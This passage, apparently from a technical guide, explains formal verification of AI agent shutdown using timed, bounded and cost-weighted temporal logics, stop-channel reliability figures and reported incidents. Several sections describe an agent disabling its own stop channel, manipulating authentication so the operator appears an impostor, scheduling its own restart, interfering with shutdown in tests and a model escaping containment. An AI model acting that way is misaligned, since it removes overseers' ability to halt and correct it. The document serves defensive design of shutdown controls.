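| StopSent | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Working | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Idle | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Loss | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Batch | 70 seconds | 40 seconds |

With the added move, a stop is possible within 45 seconds from every state, and the until formula also holds. Both checks pass, but the files are still deleted 15 seconds before the agent halts, because the deletion finishes after 25 seconds and the stop takes 40.

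The model is wrong because it treats the deletion as stopping the moment the operator presses the button. The press moves the system from Batch to StopSent, where no deletion is running, but the real deletion continues until the halt takes effect. This mistake is easy to make when durations are attached to moves, because such a model lets only one thing happen at a time.

The engineer corrects it by adding a state in which the order has gone out and the deletion is still running. From there the system moves to Stopped if the halt comes first and to Loss if the deletion finishes first. The until formula still passes, however, because one of the two moves avoids Loss and nothing in an untimed model rules that move out.

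A timed automaton, which is a transition system with clocks that all run at the same speed, does rule it out. In the standard definition, given by González and colleagues, a move can reset clocks to zero, a guard restricts the clock values at which a move can happen, and an invariant limits how long the system can stay in a state. Here, clock x starts with the deletion and clock y with the order. The deletion finishes at x = 25 and the halt takes effect at y = 30. If the order goes out at x = 10, y has reached only 15 when the deletion finishes. Loss always comes first, so the until formula correctly fails at Batch.

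The company needs both to add an automatic trigger that sends an order 2 seconds after a suspicious deletion starts and to speed up the halt to 15 seconds.

| Who sends the order | Time to send | Time to halt | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | Files lost |
| Automatic trigger | 2 seconds | 30 seconds | 32 seconds | Files lost |
| Operator | 10 seconds | 15 seconds | 25 seconds | A tie |
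| Automatic trigger | 2 seconds | 15 seconds | 17 seconds | Files saved, with 8 seconds to spare |

The automatic trigger saves the files by acting without the operator. People still have some control because they wrote the rule that sets off the trigger, but if the rule misses a harmful deletion, the operator is back in the situation in the third row. The engineer should therefore check the operator's route separately rather than treat the trigger's 17 seconds as the time for both.

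Another remedy is to make the deletion tool actually pause as soon as an order arrives. An order sent after 10 seconds would then save every file not yet deleted. Such a tool could be modelled with the automata in *Interrupt Timed Automata* (Bérard, Haddad and Sassolas, 2018), which describe tasks sharing one processor. When a higher-priority task interrupts a lower-priority one, the interrupted task's clock stops until the task resumes. No algorithm can decide reachability for automata that may stop and restart their clocks freely, but Bérard and colleagues prove that the problem is decidable for their more restricted class.

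The 25-second figure holds only if the tool destroys nothing important until the end, but a tool that deletes files one at a time might destroy a vital one in the first second. A safe comparison uses the earliest time at which harm could occur and the latest time at which the stop could take effect.

### Bounded and timed CTL

Bounded CTL limits the number of moves. E[p U≤k q] holds in a state if some path from it has q at a position j ≤ k and p at every position before j. EF≤k q is short for E[true U≤k q], and AF≤k q requires every path to reach q within k moves. The bound makes formulas shorter but cannot express anything new, because ordinary CTL can spell it out one move at a time:

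E[p U≤0 q] = q

E[p U≤k q] = q or (p and EX E[p U≤k−1 q])

Checking a formula with a deadline takes no more computation than checking the one without, because the round in which the backward search adds a state is also the fewest steps from that state to stopped. Batch joined in round 4 in the original model, so AG EF≤4 stopped holds there and AG EF≤3 stopped fails. In nuXmv's notation, EF≤4 is EBF 0..4. When moves have durations, the checker can use a shortest-path algorithm, as route planners do, to find the least time from each state to stopped and compare it with the deadline.

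Timed CTL applies the same operators to timed automata and measures real time. A state now includes the value of every clock, and a path alternates between waiting and taking transitions. EF≤45 stopped holds if some path reaches a stop after waiting at most 45 time units in total. For E[p U≤45 q], p must also hold during the waits.

Clocks can take infinitely many values, but the checker can group values that no guard could ever distinguish into finitely many "regions". The number of regions grows quickly. For n clocks, the standard upper bound is n! · 2^n multiplied by (2c + 2) for each clock, where c is the largest number the model compares that clock with. With two clocks and limits of 25 and 30, the bound is 25,792 regions for each state of the original automaton. All the company's original times are multiples of 5, so measuring in units of 5 seconds loses no precision and reduces the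 bound to 1,344. Including the automatic trigger's 2-second time would prevent this reduction, because 2 is not a multiple of 5.

Model checking timed CTL on timed automata is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Even plain reachability is PSPACE-complete with three clocks, as Bérard and colleagues note. In practice, tools merge many regions and often work well with a few clocks. In UPPAAL, a time limit requires an extra clock or an observer.

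For models with interrupted tasks, Bérard and colleagues give model-checking procedures for two fragments of timed CTL, a branching-time logic. One of these fragments can express that the system will reach a safe state within 7 time units. They also prove that no such procedure exists for a comparable timed linear-time logic.

### The fastest stop and the slowest

When the operator and the deletion tie, the halt and the loss both become possible at second 25. The until formula passes even though the files are lost on some path, because it requires only one path that saves them.

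EF≤k has the same weakness as a deadline, since it concerns the fastest possible stop. AF≤k concerns the slowest. AG AF≤45 stopped is no use for the file server, however, since, like AG AF stopped, it forbids uninterrupted work. The slowest stop is more informative when the clock starts at the order:

AG(stop-sent → AF≤30 stopped)

Metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to linear-time formulas, can express this requirement too. González and colleagues use the same pattern for a warning system that must activate within 10 seconds after a sensor detects movement. The time limit does not close the loophole of the disconnected button.

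The two measures differ most when durations vary. If the faster halt averages 15 seconds but can take anywhere from 8 to 28, a stop by the automatic trigger takes 10 to 30 seconds. A model that uses the average would show the files as safe, even though the slowest halts come too late to save them.

How quickly the operator can stop the agent may also depend on how long it stays in one state. The 40 seconds for a stop from Working include 10 for the operator's press, but the agent can leave Working after 5. If a press counts only when the agent stays in one state throughout, the operator can never stop an agent that switches between Idle and Working every 5 seconds. The console can solve this by holding the order until the agent is next in a state that accepts it. If the deletion tool accepts orders while running and the channel works, the slowest stop then takes 45 seconds from the start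 of the press: 10 for the press, up to 5 for the agent to leave Idle or Loss, and 30 for the halt.

Kanovich and colleagues draw a similar distinction for their drones, which have to keep recent pictures of certain places despite wind and limited batteries. A system is realizable if at least one path meets its goals forever, and survivable if every path does. They consider realizability too weak for some systems and survivability too expensive or unattainable for others. They place reliability between the two, which means that whatever has happened so far, the system can still continue to meet its goals. The until formula for the file server has the same structure, since it requires that a way to avoid a loss remain at every point before it.

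For systems that can do only finitely many things in a given period, Kanovich and colleagues prove that reliability is equivalent to never reaching a point of no return. Checking it is PSPACE-complete, and the theoretical complexity is lower if the check looks only a fixed time ahead. The same restriction makes sense for shutdown models. Without it, a path could contain infinitely many moves that take no time, and the files would survive on that path only because second 25 never arrived.

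### Whether any deadline exists

Sometimes an engineer doesn't have a particular deadline in mind and wants to know whether the system can meet any deadline at all. Özkan and Würdemann (2021), in *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems*, study this for systems that cannot always stay safe and therefore need to recover quickly. Their explicit resilience problem takes a number k and tests

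AG(BAD → EF≤k SAFE)

which means that from every reachable BAD state, the system can get to a SAFE state in at most k moves. The bounded resilience problem is whether any such k exists. In a shutdown model, BAD could label the need states, and SAFE could label the stopped ones.

If AG(BAD → EF SAFE) holds in a finite model, so does the bounded version, with k equal to the largest round number among the reachable BAD states. An infinite model may have no such k. For example, an agent might count as safely halted only when it has no open jobs, and the operator might cancel one job per move, so a stop with n jobs open takes n moves. If the agent can open any number of jobs, AG EF safe-halted holds, but no single k is large enough for every state.

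Neither problem is decidable for infinite systems in general. If SAFE never holds, for example, both come down to whether the system can reach a BAD state, which is undecidable. Özkan and Würdemann prove that both become decidable for "strongly well-structured" systems. In these, some states count as larger than others, and a larger state can match any move of a smaller one with a single move. Every infinite sequence of states must also contain a state that is no larger than some later one.

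Their algorithm also searches backward. It starts from the SAFE states, adds earlier states round by round, and stops when it has covered every reachable BAD state. The number of that round is the smallest possible k. If a round adds nothing new before then, no k exists. The algorithm needs a finite summary of the reachable states as input, which can be hard to obtain. Özkan and Würdemann conjecture that both problems are undecidable if a larger state may need several moves to match one move of a smaller state.

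The theorem requires every state larger than a SAFE state to be SAFE too, which is awkward for shutdown. This condition suits a requirement such as "at least one item is in stock", the kind Özkan and Würdemann use in a supply-chain example. A simple flag such as "halted" also meets it, since adding jobs to a state doesn't change the flag. But "no jobs are open" fails it, because adding jobs makes a state larger and less safe. The theorem therefore doesn't cover "no jobs are open", the stronger label that an engineer would prefer.

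### Deadlines in practice

Functional safety engineers have long worked with a deadline of this kind. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, calls it the process safety time. It is the time between a failure that could lead to a hazardous event and the point when the protective action must be complete. Detecting the failure, choosing a response and carrying it out must all fit within that time. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has a similar quantity called the fault tolerant time interval.

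If the failure is the start of a wrong deletion, the file server's process safety time is 25 seconds. The 17-second stop is within that limit, but a common rule of thumb in the process industries allows a safety function only half of the process safety time. By that standard, the company would have to shorten its stop to 12.5 seconds.

When a self-driving car on the motorway reaches the limits of what it can handle, it signals the driver to take over, but the driver may not be paying attention. In simulator studies, drivers typically respond within a few seconds, but some take much longer, especially if they were busy with something else. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds after the signal before it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop, unless the car has a severe failure. The car has to keep driving safely during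 those seconds, so the engineers' model has to let road conditions change while the driver gets ready.

According to the survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), human intervention in a robot's operation offers limited protection if operators learn of a problem too late or lack the time, information or authority to act. The survey also points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, which may need to move gradually to a lower-risk condition instead. The deadline should therefore apply to reaching the "safe-halted" state, and the engineer has to include the transition time.

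For the most capable AI models, a published figure comes from OpenAI. The company described its safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports, a central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order to halt a job. This is a claim about the slowest stop, so the matching formula uses AF:

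AG(stop-sent → AF≤35 no-output)

OpenAI's own description of the system, *Control Room*, counts the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene". The two starting points are almost the same when a monitoring program makes the decision and sends the order itself. They may be further apart when a person has to find the right job first.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains the delay. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. The limit currently covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but not yet all of its other research.

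Refusing requests prevents the model from producing anything new, but does not by itself end a program the model has already started. The file-server agent's bulk deletion needs no further output from the model, so it would run to the end unless something else interrupted it. Even if the 35 seconds included ending the deletion, the stop would come 10 seconds too late.

The figure also leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act, which process safety time includes. Noticing and deciding can take far longer than the halt. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in a September 2026 incident, before OpenAI announced Control Room, the company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it 3 minutes later. No automatic stop followed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until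 someone stopped it by hand. Another 35 seconds would have added about a third of one percent to the total of up to 168 minutes.

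## Adding the cost of intervening

The formula AG EF stopped does not account for the cost of stopping. It does not distinguish between pausing an agent that is drafting a memo and shutting down the system that holds a hospital's patient records. If the only way to stop a system is ruinous, people may never use it, even if the formula holds and the stop would come in time.

### Weighted transition systems

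A weighted transition system attaches a non-negative whole number to each move. The number can stand for seconds, but *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (2022) describes cost as the number's natural meaning. Its example is a printer that costs much more to turn on than to wake from suspension.

Weighted CTL adds a limit on the total cost of a path. Jensen, Larsen and colleagues, in *Efficient Model-Checking of Weighted CTL with Upper-Bound Constraints*, define the until operator this way. In the notation used here, E[p U{cost≤k} q] means the same as E[p U q], with the extra condition that the moves up to the state where q holds cost at most k in total. EF{cost≤k} puts the same limit on EF. The requirement that people can always afford to stop the system becomes, for a budget of 10,

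AG EF{cost≤10} stopped

The sum starts from zero in each state the checker examines, so money already spent doesn't count and the full budget is available for every new stop. If each stop costs $8,000 and the budget is $10,000, an operator who has to stop the agent every day stays within the limit but spends $2.92 million a year.

Checking such a formula takes little computation. *Efficient timed model checking for discrete-time systems* (Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, 2006) describes an algorithm for upper limits that works like the search for the fastest stop, with costs in place of times. The result also covers AG, and the running time grows at most with the square of the model's size. Requiring a stop to cost an exact amount, which nobody needs, would make the problem NP-hard, because the checker might then have to work out whether some of a given set of numbers add up to exactly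 that amount.

Jensen and colleagues also tested a search that ends as soon as it finds a path within the cost limit. With a limit of 30, it finished 85 of 180 scheduling problems within the available resources, and with a limit of 90, it finished 178. An exhaustive search finished 32 at either limit. Ending early helps less with AG EF, which needs an answer for every reachable state.

### The price of saving the files

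Suppose the company now uses the deletion tool that pauses as soon as a stop order arrives, so the six-state file-server model includes the move from Batch to StopSent and an order can save the files. Cleaning up afterwards takes staff time. In thousands of dollars, the costs are:

- from Batch to StopSent: 50, for restoring the half-finished deletion
- from StopSent to Stopped: 2, for lost work
- every other move: 0

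| State | Cheapest stop | Cheapest stop that avoids Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Idle, Working, StopSent | 2 | 2 |
| Batch | 2 | 52 |
| Loss | 2 | none, since the files are gone |

With a budget of 10, AG EF{cost≤10} stopped passes. The version that requires the stop to come before the harm,

AG(not loss → E[not loss U{cost≤10} stopped])

fails at Batch, where the only path that avoids Loss costs 52.

The lowest-cost way to stop from Batch is to let the deletion finish, lose the files and then halt the agent, because the model assigns a cost to saving the files and none to losing them. If the engineer gives the move from Batch to Loss a weight of 200, the lowest-cost stop from Batch costs 52, and both formulas fail. If the weight is only 30, the route through Loss costs 32 and again has the lowest cost, so a design would pass with a budget of 40 even though the only stop within budget destroys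 the files. Because a weighted harm can still fit within a budget, an engineer who thinks that no saving justifies the harm should keep "not loss" as a condition.

It also matters who pays. The company bears the 50, but the files may belong to its customers, and a company that counts only its own spending might well enter 0 for losing them. Separate accounts make this visible:

| Route from Batch | Cost to the company | Cost to the customers |
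|---|---|---|
| Through Loss | 2 | 200 |
| Straight to StopSent | 52 | 0 |

If each side has a budget of 10 and the engineer checks the two budgets in separate formulas, both formulas hold at Batch, because the first route stays within the company's budget and the second stays within the customers'. No route stays within both, so the budgets have to be checked on the same path.

A checker can test that directly. Since costs never fall, it can discard any path that exceeds either limit, which leaves at most 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of running totals for each state. Model checking can become undecidable for more complicated formulas, as *Symbolic Synthesis of Non-Negative Multi-Weighted Games with Temporal Objectives* (Kaufmann, Jensen and Nielsen, 2017) shows for CTL with three weights.

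### Costs that grow with time

The cost of a stop may depend on how long it takes. For example, a hospital incurs costs for every hour its records are unavailable. A priced timed automaton can represent this. It is a timed automaton in which waiting has a cost per unit of time and each move can have a fixed cost.

Bouyer, Larsen and Markey (2008), in *Model Checking One-clock Priced Timed Automata*, use the example of a system that keeps developing faults. After a fault, the cost rises by 3 per time unit until a repair begins, then by 2 during a cheap repair or 4 during an expensive one. The formula

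AG(problem → EF{cost≤47} ok)

means that whenever a fault occurs, some way of repairing it costs at most 47. The worst way costs 56, which is the limit that the AF version needs. Once a repair is under way and the clock reads x, the remaining cost is at least 45 − 2x for the cheap repair and 60 − 4x for the expensive one. The expensive repair therefore has the lower remaining cost once x passes 7.5. Shutdown can involve the same choice between an orderly procedure and an abrupt one, and the better option early in an incident may be the worse one later.

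Checking weighted CTL on weighted timed automata is PSPACE-complete with one clock and undecidable with three. Finding a minimum-cost path to a target is still decidable, and a version of UPPAAL called Cora does it. The costs in these models cannot affect the system's behavior, so an engineer can't use them to represent an operator who stops intervening once the money runs out.

### Agents that become indispensable

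The price of stopping can rise while the stop channel stays in perfect order. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, deal with this in their definition of "shutdown instructability", which has three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human requests a shutdown, the agent and any subagents shut down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the agent's behaviour leaves the human able and willing to request a shutdown whenever, on the information available, shutting down has a higher expected value than continuing.
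- Caution: the expected value of shutting down is at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral outcome.

Suppose a user depends on an agent so heavily that keeping it running is worth −5 to them and shutting it down is worth −20. A vigilant user compares the two and lets it run. The agent would obey a shutdown order, but the user never gives one and remains worse off than neutral. Caution excludes this agent because the value of shutting it down is below zero.

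With all three conditions, the user's expected value cannot fall below zero. Whenever shutting down is better, the user requests it and the agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which has an expected value of at least zero under caution.

Non-obstruction is a weaker test of human control. An agent passes if, when people's values change, it still leaves them at least as well off as a shutdown would. Carey and Everitt prove that non-obstruction is equivalent to obedience and vigilance together, as long as the changes don't make people less vigilant. An indispensable agent can pass because non-obstruction does not require caution.

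A budget on EF stopped serves a similar purpose to caution, but caution concerns an average. If a shutdown is worth +1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −50 in the other, the average is 0.49 and the agent counts as cautious. A budget under AG must hold in the hundredth case too. Carey and Everitt assume that the scale of values already reflects any aversion to such risks.

The file-server model can represent dependence as a rising weight. Suppose the administrators who used to maintain the servers by hand gradually leave, so that the move from StopSent to Stopped costs 2 in week zero and 1 more each week. Every path to a stop still exists, so AG EF stopped passes, but AG EF{cost≤10} stopped fails from week nine, when the cost reaches 11.

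A single check at deployment, with the weight fixed at 2, would miss this. The engineer can instead add the week to each state, counting from zero to "nine or later", which turns six states into 60. The formula then fails in week zero because the system can reach week nine, which gives the company nine weeks' warning. A compulsory drill in week eight that restored the manual skills would bring the weight back to 2, and the model would never reach week nine. If staff could skip the drill, the formula would still fail.

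Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, warns that people may be tempted to keep an AI running for its benefits when they ought to shut it down. Dependence is also dangerous if the system stops unexpectedly. Conitzer discusses a failsafe in which an AI's primary goal is to be shut down, so that an AI capable enough to be dangerous would break out of a deliberately weak sandbox and press its own off switch. But if it took years to escape, people might by then depend on it for their survival. Keeping the cost of a stop low is therefore worthwhile even for a system that nobody intends to stop.

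### Value judgements in the figures

A single cost figure hides value judgements, such as how many dollars to assign to an hour without patient records. Carey and Everitt face a similar difficulty, because vigilance and caution both depend on what the human truly values. If engineers could write those values down accurately, they could build an agent to pursue them directly and would need shutdown instructions much less. As a partial substitute for caution, Carey and Everitt suggest methods that favour actions with small or reversible effects, which don't require a precise account of anyone's values.

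The choice of baseline is also a judgement. If an agent saves a hospital $1 million a year, stopping it is expensive compared with keeping it, but may cost almost nothing compared with never having had it, provided that the staff can still work the old way. A budget based on the first comparison penalises an agent for being useful. Using the second shows whether the hospital has lost the ability to work without the agent.

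These are good reasons to keep costs in their own units, such as hours of outage or files lost, with a separate limit for each, so that the people who would bear a cost can dispute its limit. But they don't justify leaving costs out, because `AG EF stopped` in effect gives every move a weight of zero.

### Interventions short of a full stop

Operators can often avoid the price of a full stop by throttling, pausing or isolating the agent instead. In a specification, each grade of intervention becomes a target with its own budget. For the file-server agent, after the engineer has added the necessary states, the company might choose these:

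| Intervention | Effect | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The agent makes fewer tool calls per minute | AG EF{cost≤1} throttled |
| Pause | The agent keeps its work but takes no new actions | AG EF{cost≤2} paused |
| Isolate | The agent loses access to the company's live files | AG EF{cost≤10} isolated |
| Terminate | The agent and all its delegated jobs end safely | AG EF{cost≤60} safe-halted |

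The last budget is large enough to cover the $52,000 stop that saves the files. The four requirements have to stay separate, like those for stopping and steering. A milder intervention also must not block a stronger one. For example, cutting an agent off from the network might also cut off the operator who wants to terminate it. Checking the last requirement would expose this fault, because it also applies in states where the agent is isolated.

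An intervention can be more disruptive when no milder option exists. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A transition system of this case would have no move that barred only foreign nationals, and the lowest-cost path to compliance would include a much wider shutdown. Anthropic restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

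A cost formula overlooks this kind of staged reopening, much as the laws in Perez's survey do, if its sum ends at the stop. A second budget can cover the way back:

AG EF{cost≤10}(stopped and EF{cost≤5} working)

This means the system can always reach a stop at a cost of at most 10, and from that stop it can return to work at a cost of at most 5.

### Paying for the ability to intervene

Some costs arise even if nobody ever intervenes. Staff have to watch the agent, and waiting for their approval slows it down. An engineer who puts weights only on the moves of an intervention will miss these costs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the EU's AI Act, points out that effective oversight can make agents significantly more expensive to deploy and undermine the main reason for using them, their autonomy.

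They also find that the Act divides the work unevenly. Providers of high-risk systems must design them for human oversight and may specify measures for deployers to carry out. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and suspend its use when certain risks arise, but the Act does not clearly require them to set up the more complex measures that a provider specifies. Deployers would have to pay for those measures, so they have a reason to skip them. A provider who estimates that a safe stop costs $52,000 may be assuming backups and trained staff that the deployer never paid for.

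Gardhouse and colleagues also note that rolling back an irreversible action may be impossible. The engineer should leave such a rollback out of the model instead of giving it a very high weight, because a large enough budget will cover any finite cost.

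## Checking that the stop channel works when it is needed

In every version of the file-server model so far, the operator's stop order has worked. Real stop channels can fail, for example when a login expires, a console loses its network connection or someone changes a permission. AG EF stopped can still hold when the channel is broken, as long as someone can eventually repair it.

### A dead channel in the model

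The engineer starts with the six-state model with the improved deletion tool, in which the operator can send an order from Batch as well as from Working, and adds a flag that records whether the stop channel is up or down. This makes 12 states. The channel can fail at any time, and repairing it takes four hours. While it is down, no order can be sent or take effect, but the agent can still do everything it could before.

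AG EF stopped holds in this model. From every state in which the channel is down, the repair leads to the same state with the channel up, and from there the operator can stop the agent. But nobody can stop it during the four hours. An agent that spends 25 seconds on each deletion and 5 seconds between deletions could complete 480 of them in that time.

The formula AG(not loss → E[not loss U stopped]), which requires a way to stop before the next loss, also passes. In Batch with the channel down, one path goes through the repair, the order and the stop without visiting Loss. In reality, the deletion would finish hours before the repair, but an untimed model allows the repair to come first. Adding a deadline exposes the problem, because AG EF≤45 stopped fails once the model includes the repair time. However, this formula fails for any channel that can ever break, even one that breaks only while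 the agent is idle and nobody wants to stop it.

A more useful requirement concentrates on the need states, in which people would want to intervene if they knew the facts:

AG(need → (up and E[not loss U stopped]))

The formula means that whenever people need to intervene, the channel is already working and some path leads to a stop before any harm. The model doesn't represent the difference between good and bad deletions, so a cautious engineer labels Batch as a need state. The formula then fails because there is a path in which the agent goes from Idle to Working to Batch and the channel fails during the deletion.

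The company can change what happens when the channel fails, even though it can't prevent every failure. Suppose the channel sends the deletion tool a regular signal, and the tool won't start without the signal and pauses when it ends. The system can then never be in Batch with the channel down, so the formula holds. Railway air brakes work the same way, with air pressure holding the brakes off so that a burst hose stops the train.

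### Faults that stay hidden

The signal helps only with faults that interrupt it. If the console loses its permission to halt jobs but keeps sending the signal, the tool carries on deleting and nobody notices.

Safety engineers treat such faults separately. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on industrial safety systems, Lundteigen and Rausand explain that a fault the equipment detects disables it for roughly as long as the repair takes. An undetected fault lasts until the next test or the next real demand, whichever comes first. For example, a broken emergency button may go unnoticed for a year because, unlike a light switch, it is rarely used.

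OpenAI seems to have discovered a fault of this kind when a stop was actually needed, in the September 2026 incident described earlier. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), the company expected an automatic stop, which never came.

The standard measure for a rarely used safety device is its average probability of failure on demand. Suppose hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ, a test every T hours finds any fault, and a quick repair then makes the channel as good as new. The probability that the channel is dead t hours after a test is

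1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

as long as λt is small. This probability rises from 0 just after one test to about λT just before the next. A demand can come at any time in between, so we take the average:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

With λ = 0.0001 per hour, which is one fault in about 14 months, the results are:

| Tests | Interval T | Average probability of failure on demand | Time dead per year |
|---|---|---|---|
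| Monthly | 720 hours | 0.036 | 315 hours |
| Weekly | 168 hours | 0.0084 | 74 hours |

The last column uses the fact that the same number is also the average fraction of time the channel is dead. If the company wants the channel to work on 99% of demands, λT/2 must be at most 0.01, so T can be at most 200 hours, which allows weekly tests but not monthly ones.

The four-hour repair adds only about 4λ = 0.0004, a ninetieth of the figure for monthly tests. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that this term drops to zero if the equipment is in a safe state during the repair. For the file server, that means suspending the agent by some other route until the channel is repaired.

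When a monthly test finds that the stop channel has stopped working, it has been broken for about 15 days on average. The company should check what the agent did during the whole month, since nobody could have stopped it for some unknown part of that time.

In the transition system, the flag now needs three values: "up", "hidden fault" and "under repair". The repair move should start only from "under repair", and only a test or a failed order should change the flag from "hidden fault" to "under repair". If the model lets people repair a fault that nobody knows about, it includes a recovery path that the real system lacks.

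### Tests that miss part of the channel

The formula λT/2 assumes that the test finds every fault. Many tests check only part of a device, because a full test would interrupt the work. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, gives illustrative figures for a valve that has to close in an emergency. A full test is possible only when the plant shuts down, every four years. With that test alone, the valve's average probability of failure on demand is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months reduces it to 0.015. But the partial test misses seven sixteenths of the faults, which alone contribute 0.014, so running it more often could not bring the figure below that.

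A company might similarly test its stop button every month on an idle agent. This checks the console and the network, but not whether the deletion tool pauses mid-job. Suppose one fault in ten shows up only in a full drill, which the company holds once a year. These faults contribute 0.00001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.044, and the others 0.9 × 0.036 ≈ 0.032, so the total is 0.076, about twice the figure in the table. Testing the button weekly instead of monthly would reduce the total only to 0.051. A second full drill each year would reduce it to 0.054, with far less work than 40 extra button tests.

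Some faults escape every test because test conditions never exactly match an emergency. For example, a stop order might work when the servers are lightly loaded but time out when they are overloaded. Lundteigen (2007) describes a method that adds a separate probability for faults that only a real demand can reveal. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), a guide to calculating the reliability of safety systems with redundant parts, also includes the "residual" failures that incomplete tests miss.

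Tests also have to be much more frequent than emergencies, so that most faults show up in a test first. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate (here, the rate of emergencies) multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. With monthly tests and one emergency a year, the product is about 0.08. With monthly tests and one emergency a week, it is more than 4, and most faults would first show up in an emergency.

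Governments have begun to ask for such tests. Stan reports that California's governor signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 requiring state officials to promote a kill switch for the most advanced models and regularly verify that it still works. The scope of these checks will matter as much as their frequency.

### When the need and the fault have the same cause

A company can also install a second stop channel. If the two channels fail independently and the company tests them at the same time, the probability that both have failed t hours after a test is (λt)². The average over the test interval T is (λT)²/3, or 0.0017 with monthly tests, which is about a twentieth of the average for one channel.

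In practice, the two stop channels may not fail independently. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand defines a common-cause failure as one in which two or more items fail within a certain time because of a single shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such events can defeat the purpose of having a spare. The nuclear industry has studied them since the 1970s. If one fault in ten disables both stop channels, the shared faults contribute 0.0036 and the independent ones 0.0014, for a total of 0.005, nearly three times the figure for independent channels. The shared cause may be hard to spot because parts that look separate can depend on the same software, communication link or power supply, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns for robots.

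A more serious possibility for AI systems is that the event that makes a stop necessary also disables the stop channel. An attacker who steals an administrator's password might start a harmful deletion and lock the operator out. A network fault might give the agent wrong information about which files are in use and also cut off the console.

Suppose this happens in one emergency out of five. In the other four, the channel fails only if it already had a hidden fault.

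| Tests | Calculation | Probability that the channel fails |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.036 | 0.229 |
| Weekly | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0084 | 0.207 |

Testing more than four times as often reduces the total by less than a tenth, and no amount of testing can bring it below 0.2. If the company instead keeps monthly tests but halves the shared cause, perhaps by giving the stop channel its own password and network, the total falls to 0.132.

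The main weakness in applying the industrial formula to an AI agent is that the agent may be able to influence its own stop channel. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend the average probability of failure on demand for safety functions that operate independently of the equipment's ordinary control system. An agent may run on the same servers as its stop channel and use the same accounts, whereas an overfilling tank has no influence over its emergency valve.

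The engineer can represent a shared cause as a single move that both starts the deletion and breaks the channel. Leaving out this move can change the result of the logical check as well as the probabilities. The formula for need states passed when the deletion tool received the signal, because the tool never deletes while the channel is down. But an attacker who disables the halt command and leaves the signal running can take the system directly from Working to Batch while the channel is down, which makes the formula fail.

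Redundancy in the AI itself makes it harder to stop. Stan relays that large models run across data centres designed to avoid single points of failure, and that a company may not control all of these data centres. If ten sites each have separate stop machinery with the fault rate above, and the company tests all ten together every month, at least one site fails to stop on about 29% of demands.

### What the agent can do to the channel

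Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, but Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for self-preservation as only "weakly plausible" because the scenarios were artificial. A formal model should therefore include among the agent's possible moves any change it could make to the stop channel, whether or not anyone expects it to do so.

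Such a change can be accidental. The file-server agent tidies directories, so it might archive a configuration file that the stop program needs. The agent might also interfere with the check on who is giving orders. Barrett and colleagues include a scenario in which an AI manipulates the authentication mechanism so that the real operator appears to be an impostor. The operator's console would still work, but the agent would ignore the operator's orders.

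λT/2 doesn't apply to these moves, because it assumes that faults occur without regard to tests or emergencies. An agent might break the channel just after a test, or just before a deletion. If it is free to do so whenever it likes, the lowest probability of a successful stop over all its policies can be zero, however rarely the hardware fails. AG EF stopped would still pass if people could always repair the damage, even though the agent could break the channel again after every repair.

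To check whether the agent can disable the stop channel, the engineer can copy the model, allow only the agent to change the channel in the copy, and test AG up. If the test fails, the counterexample is an ordinary path that ends with the agent disabling the channel, and it shows which permission to remove. If the test passes, no agent with the same permissions can disable the channel, as long as the model includes every change those permissions allow.

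### Whether the stop ends the harm

The agent must also stay stopped. A watchdog program may restart it, or the agent may have scheduled a task to restart itself at midnight. The earlier definition of a lasting halt excludes both, since the system can leave that state only when a human orders a restart. The file-server model meets this condition because only the operator can move the system out of Stopped.

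In that model, a stop that lasts also prevents further losses, but only because Stopped and Loss are separate states. On a real server, the agent may have halted while a deletion program that it started is still running. The engineer therefore has to record the condition of the files separately from the condition of the agent, so that a state can be labelled both "stopped" and "loss". The requirement is then

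AG(stopped → not E[not restart U loss])

which means that once the agent has stopped, no path leads to a loss before a human orders a restart. If the deletion program survives the agent, the formula fails. It also fails if the files were already gone when the agent stopped, because the present state counts. An engineer who wants to ignore old losses can use a label for new losses instead.

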